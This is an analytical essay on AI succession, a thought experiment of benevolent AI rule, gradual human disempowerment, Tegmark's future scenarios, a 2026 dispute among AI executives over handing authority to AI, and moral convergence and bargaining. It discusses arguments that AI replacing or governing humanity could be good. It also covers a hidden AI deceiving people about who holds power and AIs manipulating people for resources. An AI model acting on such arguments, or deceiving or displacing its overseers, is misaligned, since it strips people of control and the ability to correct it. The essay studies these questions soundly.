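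Not everyone who defends succession wants strange successors. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a critique of the idea, one reader suggested replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Many people would find its values familiar and even kind. If they still objected, they would need another reason, such as the sameness of billions of copies or the absence of humans.

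Christiano still preferred aligned AI, even if people knew how to build a good successor that was unaligned, because aligned AI would give them time to think before making an irreversible choice. He proposed the good successor as a Plan B in case alignment proved too hard.

### Killing people and what comes afterwards

In the scenario of 2400, nobody is killed. Alexander describes the opposite case, in which an alien fleet comes to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, and they have hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. He thinks siding with the humans isn't speciesism, just as it wouldn't have been racism for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. The aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs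 that didn't want to replace us by force.

This is a strong argument against killing people, but it can't show that the future should be human. We can change the story so that the aliens arrive in 2401, after the last human has died of old age, and violate nobody's rights. Anyone who still wishes the aliens had found people there cares about something besides how humans are replaced.

The next table separates the deaths from what follows them. Each row assumes that the AIs are conscious and happy, and that a person holds only the view named in that row.

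| View | People die out peacefully, AIs follow | AIs kill everyone, then flourish | People die out peacefully, nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | Not bad | Terrible | Not bad |
| Impersonal utilitarian | Good | Almost as good | Terrible |
| Humanity should continue | Terrible | Terrible | Terrible |
| Rights come first | Wrongs nobody | Gravely wrong | Wrongs nobody |

(On a person-affecting view, a peaceful end would still be bad for any living people who dearly wanted humanity to continue.)

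Most readers will find the verdict in the second row the hardest to accept. If the AI civilisation had 10²³ members at a time, as Bostrom imagined for humans, the eight billion victims would be less than a ten-trillionth of that number. If the only choices were the massacre and a human future, a strict utilitarian would have to prefer the massacre even if they expected the AIs to create only 0.0001% more welfare than humans would. One of Barnett's readers compared this to Nazi thinking, in which genocide is fine if better people replace the victims. The reader accepted that classical utilitarianism may imply this, and rejected the theory for that reason.

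Barnett denied that he thought extinction was fine. He wrote that the deaths of eight billion people would be "unbelievably bad", but not *astronomically* bad, because a valuable civilisation could still follow. He doesn't want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force.

This answer shows that Barnett is not a strict utilitarian either. He cares impartially about future beings but has special concern for people now alive, and he thinks this concern counts against a long delay because AI might save many of them from ageing. He thinks delay is probably bad for them if the risk of extinction is below about one in three, a figure he takes from Jones, who reached it for only one set of preferences. The people Barnett criticises are also partial, but to humanity as a whole, including humans not yet born. He considers his partiality to the living more reasonable because it is concern for actual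 individuals rather than an abstract category. That is a value judgement, which someone expecting great-grandchildren might not share.

Kulveit's objection to succession is largely about who has the right to decide. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he writes, so replacement would mainly have to come about through force or trickery, and neither makes it right. He adds that people alive today have no right to make this choice for everyone who might come later, especially while they understand so little about consciousness that they might destroy something valuable without noticing. He allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to AI. Most of his essay, however, explains why belief in succession spreads, for instance because it lets people who build dangerous AI see themselves as heroes. One reader objected that someone could write much the same essay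 about people who fear AI; in either case, a motive for holding a belief doesn't show whether the belief is true.

The worry about trickery also applies to the peaceful scenario. Kulveit notes that some ChatGPT personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be much more persuasive. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans may die out because sex robots are more fun than real relationships. Suppose the last human of 2400 had no children for this reason, and the AIs had designed the robots to have that effect. Everyone involved was happy and made their own choices. To a strict utilitarian, the AIs' intent matters only if it affects someone's welfare. People who care about how humans are replaced could see that intent as making an otherwise acceptable ending a conquest.

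## A well-run world that humans do not govern

Suppose that by 2080 AI systems govern humanity. They write the laws, set taxes, judge criminal cases and decide which research to fund, and they do it extremely well. There is no war or poverty, most people live to 120 in good health, and they are happier than any earlier generation. Everyone has about the same income. People can complain, and the AIs listen, but no vote, court or parliament can overrule or replace them. Everyone who discusses the scenario accepts that the AIs will go on ruling well for as long as humanity lasts.

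Ingrid, who counts only total welfare, thinks this world is wonderful. Paul, who dislikes gaps in wealth and health, may well agree with her this time because this world has none. A third person, Nadia, thinks something has gone badly wrong because people no longer run their own world, even though she can't point to anyone who is sick, poor or unhappy.

### What counts as welfare

Ingrid's verdict depends partly on what she means by welfare. If she means feeling good, she should approve. If she means getting what one wants, she has to ask how many people still want to govern themselves, and since people are content, few can want it badly. But some philosophers think that achievement, or being in charge of one's own life, makes a person's life better even if they wouldn't miss it. If Ingrid agrees, she has to count the loss of self-government as a loss of welfare and weigh it against some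 forty extra years of life. She would probably still approve, though with less confidence.

A utilitarian can also oppose AI rule because of its effects. John Stuart Mill made this kind of argument against human despots in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), rejecting the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were good. He imagined "one man of superhuman mental activity" managing everything for a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings would develop under him. Mill expected their mental abilities to decline, because people with no say in public affairs have little reason to think about them.

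That is a plausible prediction. We can set it aside by supposing that people in 2080 are as curious, well informed and public-spirited as people are now. Ingrid would then have nothing to worry about, but Nadia would still object.

### Nozick's machines

The best-known argument that feeling good isn't all that matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Nobody would have to stay outside to look after others, because everyone could plug in.

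Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine because we want to do certain things, not only feel as if we were doing them, and because we want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. He also disliked the idea of living in a world no deeper than the one the machine's builders had made.

Ingrid can reply that the cures, friends and children of 2080 are real, unlike those a person would experience in the tank. But Nozick was also disturbed by an imagined "result machine", which would produce in the real world whatever results a person would have produced. What bothered him most about such machines was "their living of our lives for us". This objection is closer to Nadia's complaint, because the AIs of 2080 cure the diseases and settle the disputes that people would otherwise have worked on.

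How much people lose in this way depends on who they are. A cancer researcher loses the chance to find a cure, but an amateur pianist loses very little because she never expected to be the best. Chess players still enjoy chess even though computers beat them all. Most people have never governed anything, and in a country with 100 million voters, one vote almost never changes the result. If self-government matters only because each person gets to make a difference, most voters would lose little without it.

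People may also refuse the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had been inside such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay in.

We can reverse the case of 2080 in the same way. Suppose Nadia had been born into that world, and people could take power back but would then live to 80 instead of 120. If she would decline, her objection to handing over power probably comes partly from being used to a world that people govern. If she would accept, she values self-government very highly.

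### The power to refuse

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different reason to object. He argues that freedom requires the absence of *domination*, and that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis. Interference is arbitrary in his sense if nothing forces the one who interferes to respect the interests and opinions of the people affected. A slave with a kind master, for example, may go through life without any interference, and would then be free on a common view of freedom as non-interference. On Pettit's view the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

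The AIs of 2080 resemble the kind master. They always do what is good for people, but people can't make them do so. If their builders made them incapable of turning cruel, people don't have the slave's reason for fear, which is that a master can change his mind. But they still have no control over the AIs, and Pettit thinks that power is arbitrary unless those subject to it can effectively contest its use.

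Pettit doesn't require people to make every decision themselves. Suppose the AIs still run everything, but people vote every ten years on whether to take back some or all of the power. They have a real ability to take it back but never choose to. Pettit could accept this version. Someone who values active self-government would find it only slightly better than the original, because people still don't govern, and a cancer researcher still has no more to discover.

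Ingrid would see no benefit in a vote that never changes anything, and would want to abolish it if people might use it foolishly. So she disagrees with Pettit about whether people should keep the power to refuse, even when both know exactly how often people will use it.

### Five of Tegmark's futures

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. Some involve human extinction or a ban on AI research. Five of the others combine the values at issue here in different ways.

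| Scenario | What people get | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | A good life under strict rules that most people welcome | Self-government and the power to refuse |
| Protector god | Happiness and a feeling of control | Actual control, and knowledge of who has it |
| Enslaved god | Human control over a superintelligence | Protection from whoever controls it |
| Egalitarian utopia | Equality and peace, with a guaranteed income | Private property |
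| Gatekeeper | An AI that interferes as little as possible | Technological progress beyond a certain point |

The **benevolent dictator** scenario closely resembles the world of 2080. In the book, the AI divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, so a religious person can live among fellow believers and someone else can spend a week studying physics. People can choose much about how they live, but they have no say in the direction of humanity. Tegmark expects some of them to resent this or to find their lives hollow. This matters to Ingrid because resentment lowers welfare, but Nadia would object even if nobody resented the arrangement.

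The **protector god** intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in charge, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. If people are happier when they feel in control, Ingrid may prefer this AI to the dictator. But staying hidden limits how much the AI can help, because a sudden end to all disease would reveal it. For Nadia and Pettit, the secrecy makes matters worse, since people can't contest decisions they don't know anyone is making. Nozick's worry about the tank also applies, because people are deceived about something as important as who is in charge.

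A less extreme version of this could arise without any plan to deceive. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, describes "agenda control" in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. People still make the final choice, but AI selects the options they see, and they never learn what it left out. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. Boudreaux values agency because it lets people set and pursue everything else they care about. That is a strong reason to protect agency in an uncertain world, but a weaker one in 2080, when the AIs already secure most of what people want.

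In the **enslaved god** scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth. Even people who want humans in charge may have reason to object, because control may rest with a handful of people, who could then dominate everyone else more completely than any past ruler. The arrangement would also be slavery if the AI is conscious.

The **egalitarian utopia** would suit Paul, and Nadia too if people govern it democratically. Conn's description includes people who have merged with machines or live as software, but no superintelligence, so some cures may come late or never. Nozick would have objected to this society because it abolishes property. He argued, in the book where he described the experience machine, that people are entitled to what they acquire fairly.

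The **gatekeeper** is a superintelligence whose only task is to prevent another one. People keep nearly all their power, but one law that they can never repeal blocks technological progress. Someone who mainly wants self-government might think this a fair trade. In Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient, the gatekeeper neither operates nor lets anyone else operate.

Tegmark also invited the public to choose among the twelve. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 people, who also said who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. Anyone could take part on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. These people chose themselves, many of them presumably because they were interested in AI or in the book, so the survey doesn't have the margin of error of less than one percentage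 point that a random sample of that size would have. The charts can show that a given future has real supporters, but not what the public wants, however many people answer.

It is also hard to infer people's values from their choices. One person might reject the enslaved god because slavery is wrong, and another because they expect the AI to escape. The same problem arises with a later survey of American adults. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of them thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. Someone who makes that forecast could still be delighted with a world that AI ran well.

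### A small share of a very rich world

People could also lose control without deciding to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this might happen. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and better. Governments then get their revenue from taxes on AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to citizens, whose work and taxes they no longer need. Companies use their growing wealth to push laws and culture towards more automation. Anyone who holds back loses to competitors. No AI has to rebel or plot. Kulveit and his colleagues think the process could end in extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to live well.

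Matthew Barnett, who had defended the moral value of AI civilisations, replied to Kulveit that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good. He compared humans to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost relative power, but many were no worse off, and most other people gained. Humans and AIs with different goals could likewise benefit from trading with each other. He added that if AIs have interests that count morally, they should be free to pursue them, as grown children are.

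Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to trade once machines did everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property and could live off it as retirees do. Turner then asked whether AIs wouldn't also be better at managing capital, and so end up owning all of it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit's paper, suggests that people who own capital can have an AI invest it for them. But it notes that only a small fraction of people would own much, which brings back the problem of unequal wealth.

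Turner could be right about shares and still be wrong that people would become poor. Suppose humans and AIs each start with half of all capital. After spending, human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%. A century later, humans are about 130 times as rich as when they started, and they own just under 1% of the total. Barnett's argument implies that this could be a perfectly good outcome. Ingrid would agree, as long as the money still bought what people needed. It might not buy much land or energy, since the AIs would have about a hundred times as much to bid with.

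The two also disagreed about whether the law would protect people. Barnett pointed out that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear because laws protect them. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Human laws grew up among people of roughly similar strength, each of whom had something to fear from a lawless world, and this weakens Barnett's comparison. AIs might still respect human property if the same laws protected AIs from each other. Nearly everything in Barnett's optimistic picture depends on whether they would, which is a question of fact.

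Even if Barnett is right that the laws hold, a disagreement about values remains. The aristocrats lost their privileges, but they could vote like everyone else in the democracies that followed. Retirees can vote too. Humans in Barnett's future might have comfort and legal rights but no share in making the laws. Someone like Nadia could therefore welcome the decline of the aristocracy and still object to the decline of humanity.

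Pettit's theory gives a less clear answer here than in the case of 2080. He holds that only an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, can dominate people. If people lose influence through a system of competition between thousands of firms and governments, they may be powerless without any agent dominating them. Anyone who objects to that outcome needs a reason other than Pettit's.

### The public dispute of November 2026

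By late 2026, people well beyond the AI industry were debating whether good results would justify giving up control. In an October 2026 New York Times essay, Klein asked American readers to imagine a button that would make China by far the leading power, so advanced that Americans could hardly follow what was happening. Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they could never regain the lead. He then replaced China with AI in the scenario.

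Klein's button tests something slightly different from the case of 2080. A Dane already lives in a world whose direction other countries mostly decide, but she still votes in her own country's elections. Someone could press the button because they don't mind living in a minor country, and still refuse to let AI run their own. Someone else could refuse to press it because they distrust the Chinese government, and that distrust is partly a prediction about how that government would behave.

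Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, gave a lecture on the subject at Harvard the same month. In the published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he argues that many people in the field quietly expect human primacy to end. A company that runs better without human managers will drop them, and if this happens everywhere, markets will come to serve machines as much as people. Ball allows that people might benefit tremendously. But in August he had already written, in *These Parchment Barriers*, that no amount of discovery or growth would be worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy he feared. Even a perfect forecast of the benefits would not change the mind of someone who holds that premise.

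Ball has said less about why humans should stay in charge. According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* in The Harvard Salient, a student paper, he argued that people built civilisation and that this history justifies their continued control. The writer replied that Ball had not explained what makes human rule valuable. The criticism is fair, because a duke in 1800 could also have said that his ancestors built the country, and few people now think that this entitled him to run it.

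The dispute became a public quarrel on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She linked this view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, and reported that executives at rival companies were pushing back.

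Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said he opposes AI that governs society but often favours AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

The main remarks are different kinds of claims. The table draws on Mills and Castro and on two other reports, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* and Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*.

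| Speaker | Remark | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief | It is hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are | Forecast |
| Wang | People should not accept a "handover" of society to AI | Value |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Curing cancer at the price of all agency and control is "a terrible sales pitch" | Value, or a forecast of what the public will accept |
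| Amodei, in 2024 | AI systems will lead research groups and give orders to humans | Forecast |
| Amodei, in February 2026 | People will want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI | Value, together with a forecast that AI will decide better |
| Amodei, in November 2026 | Society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security | Value |

Amodei's denial and Mills's report can both be true, since he spoke for himself and she described what some of his employees think. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Some of those remarks are easy to reconcile with his answer, because he can predict that AI will lead research groups without recommending that it run a country. A passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile, because in it he mentions, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according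 to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That looks more like governing than like driving a car, although he added that the AIs could derive their judgements from human values, and he didn't recommend the idea.

Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the answer matches what Amodei has said in public all along. He also considers the Axios report uncharitable, since everyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions. The wording added to the confusion, because the reported view was that people should give up *some decision-making power*, but the headline was about surrendering *free will*. A passenger in a driverless car gives up some decision-making power without surrendering free will.

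**Facts.** The largest factual question is whether people can keep control of superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz knows of no workable plan for keeping control except not building it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that people can stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI, but according to Mowshowitz, even Barak thinks the current path leads to a loss of control. If Mowshowitz is right, anyone who holds Wang's or Altman's stated values should want to stop the race to superintelligence, but Meta and OpenAI are both in it. In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills quoted Amodei accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". If control is impossible, that charge also applies to Amodei's own company.

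Whether letting AI do many separate tasks leads to letting it govern is also a question of fact. Amodei's distinction is clear in principle, but Kulveit and Boudreaux both describe how people could sensibly delegate one task after another until nobody is in charge.

The three executives express similar values. Altman said at a conference in November that people should go on making decisions, inventing things and shaping their own future, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Amodei's statement is the most useful evidence of values because he granted the other side's facts for the sake of argument. He wrote that even if autocracy made better decisions than democracy, as its defenders have long claimed, that would not justify giving up self-government, and he applied the same argument to AI. So he has publicly sided with Nadia on the world of 2080. Barnett sides with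 Ingrid, at least in part, and perhaps some of the unnamed employees do too.

They might disagree about harder cases. Suppose human judges convict an innocent person in 5% of trials and AI judges do so in 1%. Someone who would happily ride in a driverless car could still want a human judge, because a judge has power over other people and citizens can hold her to account. Someone else would say that four more wrongful convictions in every hundred trials are far too many to accept for the sake of having a human judge. Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. What he, Altman and Wang said in November doesn't settle whether criminal trials are among those cases, and neither would better figures on wrongful convictions.

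## Would reflection or bargaining remove the disagreement?

Ingrid, Paul and Nadia disagree even after they accept the same forecast. They might agree after thinking for much longer, and AI could help them think. If they still disagreed, they could bargain, or adopt a rule that combines their different values into one decision.

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine the first two of these possibilities in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for a world with advanced AI. They are pessimistic about reflection and more hopeful about bargaining.

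### What convergence would require

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and would want to bring such a future about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It would fail to happen if people all agreed on a false view, or if they agreed on the truth but didn't act on it, like someone who believes they ought to give more to charity and never does. The essay assumes reasonably good conditions, meaning that humanity survives and nobody makes irreversible decisions too early.

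Convergence in the essay's sense also requires people to want to do whatever is best. Suppose Alice helps the poor, then learns that something else would do more good. She will switch if she helps the poor because she wants to do whatever is best, but she will carry on if she helps them only because she cares about them.

This is a very high standard, because Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters could miss that range if they disagree about which experiences are the happiest, or about what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. So even if the essay is right that convergence is unlikely, Ingrid and Paul might still come to agree about the cures of 2050, because that requires much less convergence.

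### Agreement so far

One argument for optimism is that people already agree on a great deal. Almost everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, and many apparent moral disagreements rest on different beliefs about facts, as Koçak and colleagues found in disputes over AI. Perhaps people share the same basic values, and better information would be enough to show it.

Forethought replies that people agree on health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfying people's desires will both try to cure malaria. But once AI has cured every disease, they may disagree about what to do next. The most pleasant life possible might be a state of constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second person might consider nearly worthless.

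This is a strong reply, and it applies to Ingrid and Nadia. Today they would probably vote the same way on most public health questions. They disagree about the world of 2080 because the AIs have already provided health and peace, which leaves mainly self-government to argue about.

People also have reasons to conform. In the 19th century, the American government heavily pressured the Mormon Church to give up polygamy. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such cases show that agreement can come from pressure rather than insight. But the Mormons' later disapproval seems sincere, so pressure to get along with others could also keep people's values similar in the future.

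Their third reply is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. *Convergence and Compromise* compares reflection to a random walk, in which the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time. On this model, a hundred times as much reflection would leave two people's values ten times as far apart on average.

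That result depends on the walk being random. If good arguments draw people towards the same conclusions, as they do in mathematics, two people who start far apart will move closer together. The comparison assumes that nothing draws people together, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

### Moral progress

The other argument for optimism is that moral views have improved over the past few centuries, for example on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women. Whatever caused this improvement might continue until people agree on the remaining moral questions.

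A Forethought essay points out that people with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. It quotes the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined someone watching the sun set over the sea. The glints on the waves form a line that points straight at her, and she thinks how lucky she is to be standing there.

Liberal values may also have spread because liberal societies did well economically, and this advantage could disappear once the economy no longer needs human workers. Many past reforms came about because the victims of injustice protested and went on strike. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that, and neither can AIs designed never to complain.

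Values may not even be converging now. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that Western countries and the rest of the world have moved apart over the past 40 years on subjects such as divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality. Moorhouse and MacAskill had not checked the study closely, and its result depends on which values the researchers chose to measure.

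These objections show that past progress is weak evidence of future agreement, but argument may still have some effect. Many people who campaigned against slavery were in no danger of being enslaved and had little to gain from abolition.

### Better advice

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical mistakes and think of moral arguments that no human would. But people may not want to act on what they learn. Suppose a man about to buy his partner a birthday present suspects that, after a million years of reflection, he would find no justification for putting his partner's interests above a stranger's. He will probably buy the present anyway. Forethought also compares future users of AI to politicians, who choose advisers to help them carry out their programme, not to tell them that it is fundamentally wrong.

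Great wealth might make people more generous, since there is only so much they can usefully spend on themselves, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. The essay estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that reflection may not remove the disagreement, whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, they may seem so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, people with different starting points have little reason to end up in the same place. They would have to decide how much each kind of good matters, how far to trust their first intuitions, and how much they are willing to let reflection change them.

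The second half of this argument seems stronger than the first. Nobody knows how strange the moral truth would be, and people sometimes give up things they enjoy because an argument convinces them, as many vegetarians have done. But if there is no moral truth, exact agreement on so many questions would be a remarkable coincidence.

### Have people simply not thought enough?

Derek Parfit was more hopeful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested in 1984 that it is too early to conclude anything from moral philosophers' disagreement, because people have pursued moral reasoning without religion for only a short time, and religion may have held it back, as it once held back science. He therefore thought it was not irrational to hope for the kind of agreement scientists reach. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories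 support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

The comparison with science is only partly reassuring. A false theory in chemistry will eventually predict something that doesn't happen, but it is less clear what would show Paul that he is wrong about inequality.

Richard Brandt's work on the Hopi and John Doris and Alexandra Plakias's work on cultures of honour suggest that some moral disagreements would remain even if people agreed on the facts. Brandt reported that Hopi children kept birds on strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. He found no factual belief, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, that would explain why the adults didn't object. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has questioned whether an outside observer can ever be sure of having ruled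 out every such belief.

Doris and Plakias relied partly on an experiment by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who sent American employers letters from invented job applicants. One applicant admitted killing a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and another had stolen cars. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern employers to the first applicant, but not to the second.

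The usual reply is that neither the Hopi adults nor the employers had reflected enough. David Brink, for instance, thinks people should adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together, and nobody has shown that these disagreements would remain if everyone did that. It is a fair reply to this evidence, since an employer answering a letter has probably not worked out general principles about violence.

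It works less well for moral philosophers, who study moral questions for a living and still disagree. Brian Leiter therefore treats disputes among philosophers, such as those between utilitarians and followers of Kant, as the more telling cases. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites recent research that found clear majorities among ethicists in several practical debates. Those majorities could be a sign of progress, or they could reflect who becomes an ethicist and what their teachers believed.

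Anyone can keep blaming a disagreement on too little reflection unless they say in advance how much would be enough. Even if Parfit's hope is justified, it could be of no use to people who have to decide about AI in the next few decades.

### Does one of them have to be mistaken?

Suppose Ingrid and Paul reflect as well as anyone can and still disagree about the world of 2050. How to interpret their disagreement depends on what moral judgements are, and philosophers dispute that too.

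| View of morality | What the remaining disagreement is | Is someone mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Two beliefs about what is good that can't both be true | Yes, if the question has a definite answer |
| Expressivism | Two attitudes that conflict, such as approval and disapproval | Neither needs to be wrong about any fact |
| Simple subjectivism | Two reports, each about the speaker's own attitude | No, both can be true |
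| Relativism about who is judging | One claim, which is true by some standards and false by others | Yes, by any one standard, but no standard is the correct one for everybody |
| Error theory | Two beliefs about moral facts, which don't exist | Yes, both |

Simple subjectivism has trouble explaining why Ingrid and Paul are arguing. If she means only "I approve of this world" and he means only "I don't", each can accept what the other says. Relativists can avoid this problem if they let the truth of a claim depend on who is judging it. Ingrid and Paul then make opposite claims about the same thing, and anyone judging them can accept at most one. On the expressivist view, which Stevenson held, Ingrid can still call Paul wrong, but in doing so she expresses her own attitude.

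A realist can also allow that some moral questions have no definite answer. There may be no fact about exactly how much inequality would outweigh a cure for cancer. But if the most disputed questions were like this, we would expect the most careful people to notice and stop being confident, and often they don't.

Even if realism is true and Ingrid is right, she might not know that she is. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that your belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think them mistaken than yourself. If Paul is as well informed and careful as Ingrid, perhaps she should be less sure of her verdict. Others reply that she may reasonably stand by it.

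Ingrid and Paul live in the same society, which has to adopt some policy on AI before philosophers settle which of these views is correct.

### Trading with people who have different values

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes how people can cooperate without agreeing. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. Both think Oxfam is a good charity, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000, and each thinks the world is better for it.

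The deal can work even if they disagree about some of the facts. Suppose each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then thinks the two gifts together are worth the same as a $500 gift to their own side. They should still accept the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. People who want to pause AI and people who want to speed it up could make a similar deal if both sides value AI safety research.

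Voters made such trades in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, when websites matched people in different states who agreed to vote for each other's preferred candidate. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later held that such swaps were legal. In 2012 another site offered to cancel out donations to the Republicans and Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of the rules on political donations.

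Forethought expects the gains from trade to be far larger in a future with advanced AI. In its main example, most people want a future that looks good by common-sense standards, and a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way, and the second takes all the other reachable galaxies.

Suppose the majority would get 95% of everything it wants from a good Milky Way and only 5% from the other galaxies. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally, so one galaxy among billions hardly matters to them. Without a deal, a political contest will decide which group controls everything, and the majority has a 90% chance of winning. Each group considers the other's future worthless.

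| | Expected value without a deal | Value with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% of the best possible | 95% |
| Utilitarians | 10% of the best possible | Almost 100% |

Both groups prefer the deal, though neither has changed its mind about what is good. But the terms depend on how much power each group has. If the majority had a 98% chance of winning, it would refuse this deal and demand at least three-fifths of the other galaxies as well. The utilitarians should accept that too, since two-fifths of the galaxies is much better than a 2% chance of all of them.

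A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests a similar compromise may be possible between people who want humanity to continue forever and people who want AI successors. For example, humans could keep the Earth and the nearest stars while the AIs settled more distant ones.

### Disagreements that are hard to trade away

Such a deal works because the two sides care about different things or different places. It would work much less well for Paul if he objects to inequality even between people who will never meet, because giving the unequal societies their own galaxy wouldn't satisfy him. Forethought notes that similar values can make trade harder. Two groups that each care only about worshipping their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

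Sometimes both sides can get nearly all they want from the same resources. For example, if one group values only bliss and the other only wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. The essay argues that this is unlikely to work when each side wants as much as possible of something very specific, because the best way to produce one thing probably won't be the best way to produce another.

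The launch of superintelligence is also hard to bargain over because everyone faces the same risk of extinction and has to share one launch date. In the example based on Bostrom's work, the person who counted only people now alive wanted to launch after eight months, while the person who counted a billion years of future lives wanted to wait about 160 years.

Ord discusses a similar problem on a smaller scale, in which two people can achieve more by working together on one project but disagree about which one. They can toss a coin, or the one who gets their way can give something to a cause the other cares about. A coin toss would suit neither side well here, but the people who want to wait could pay for research into ageing, so that fewer people die in the meantime. This deal would not fully close the gap between their preferred dates, but it would give both sides something they want.

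### Trust, threats and power

Each party to a trade has to believe that the other will keep the agreement, and that the other would not have done the same thing without it. Forethought thinks superintelligence could help with the first by making contracts that nobody can break. It would help less with the second. A group that accepts payment for leaving distant galaxies alone may never have intended to settle them, and Ord notes that even the people involved may not know what they would otherwise have done.

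People could also behave worse to get paid for stopping. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat could start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay her to stop. Ord thinks this would limit the gains from trade but wouldn't make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that had this effect.

Forethought considers threats more dangerous. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, which puts them at a disadvantage against people like Alice.

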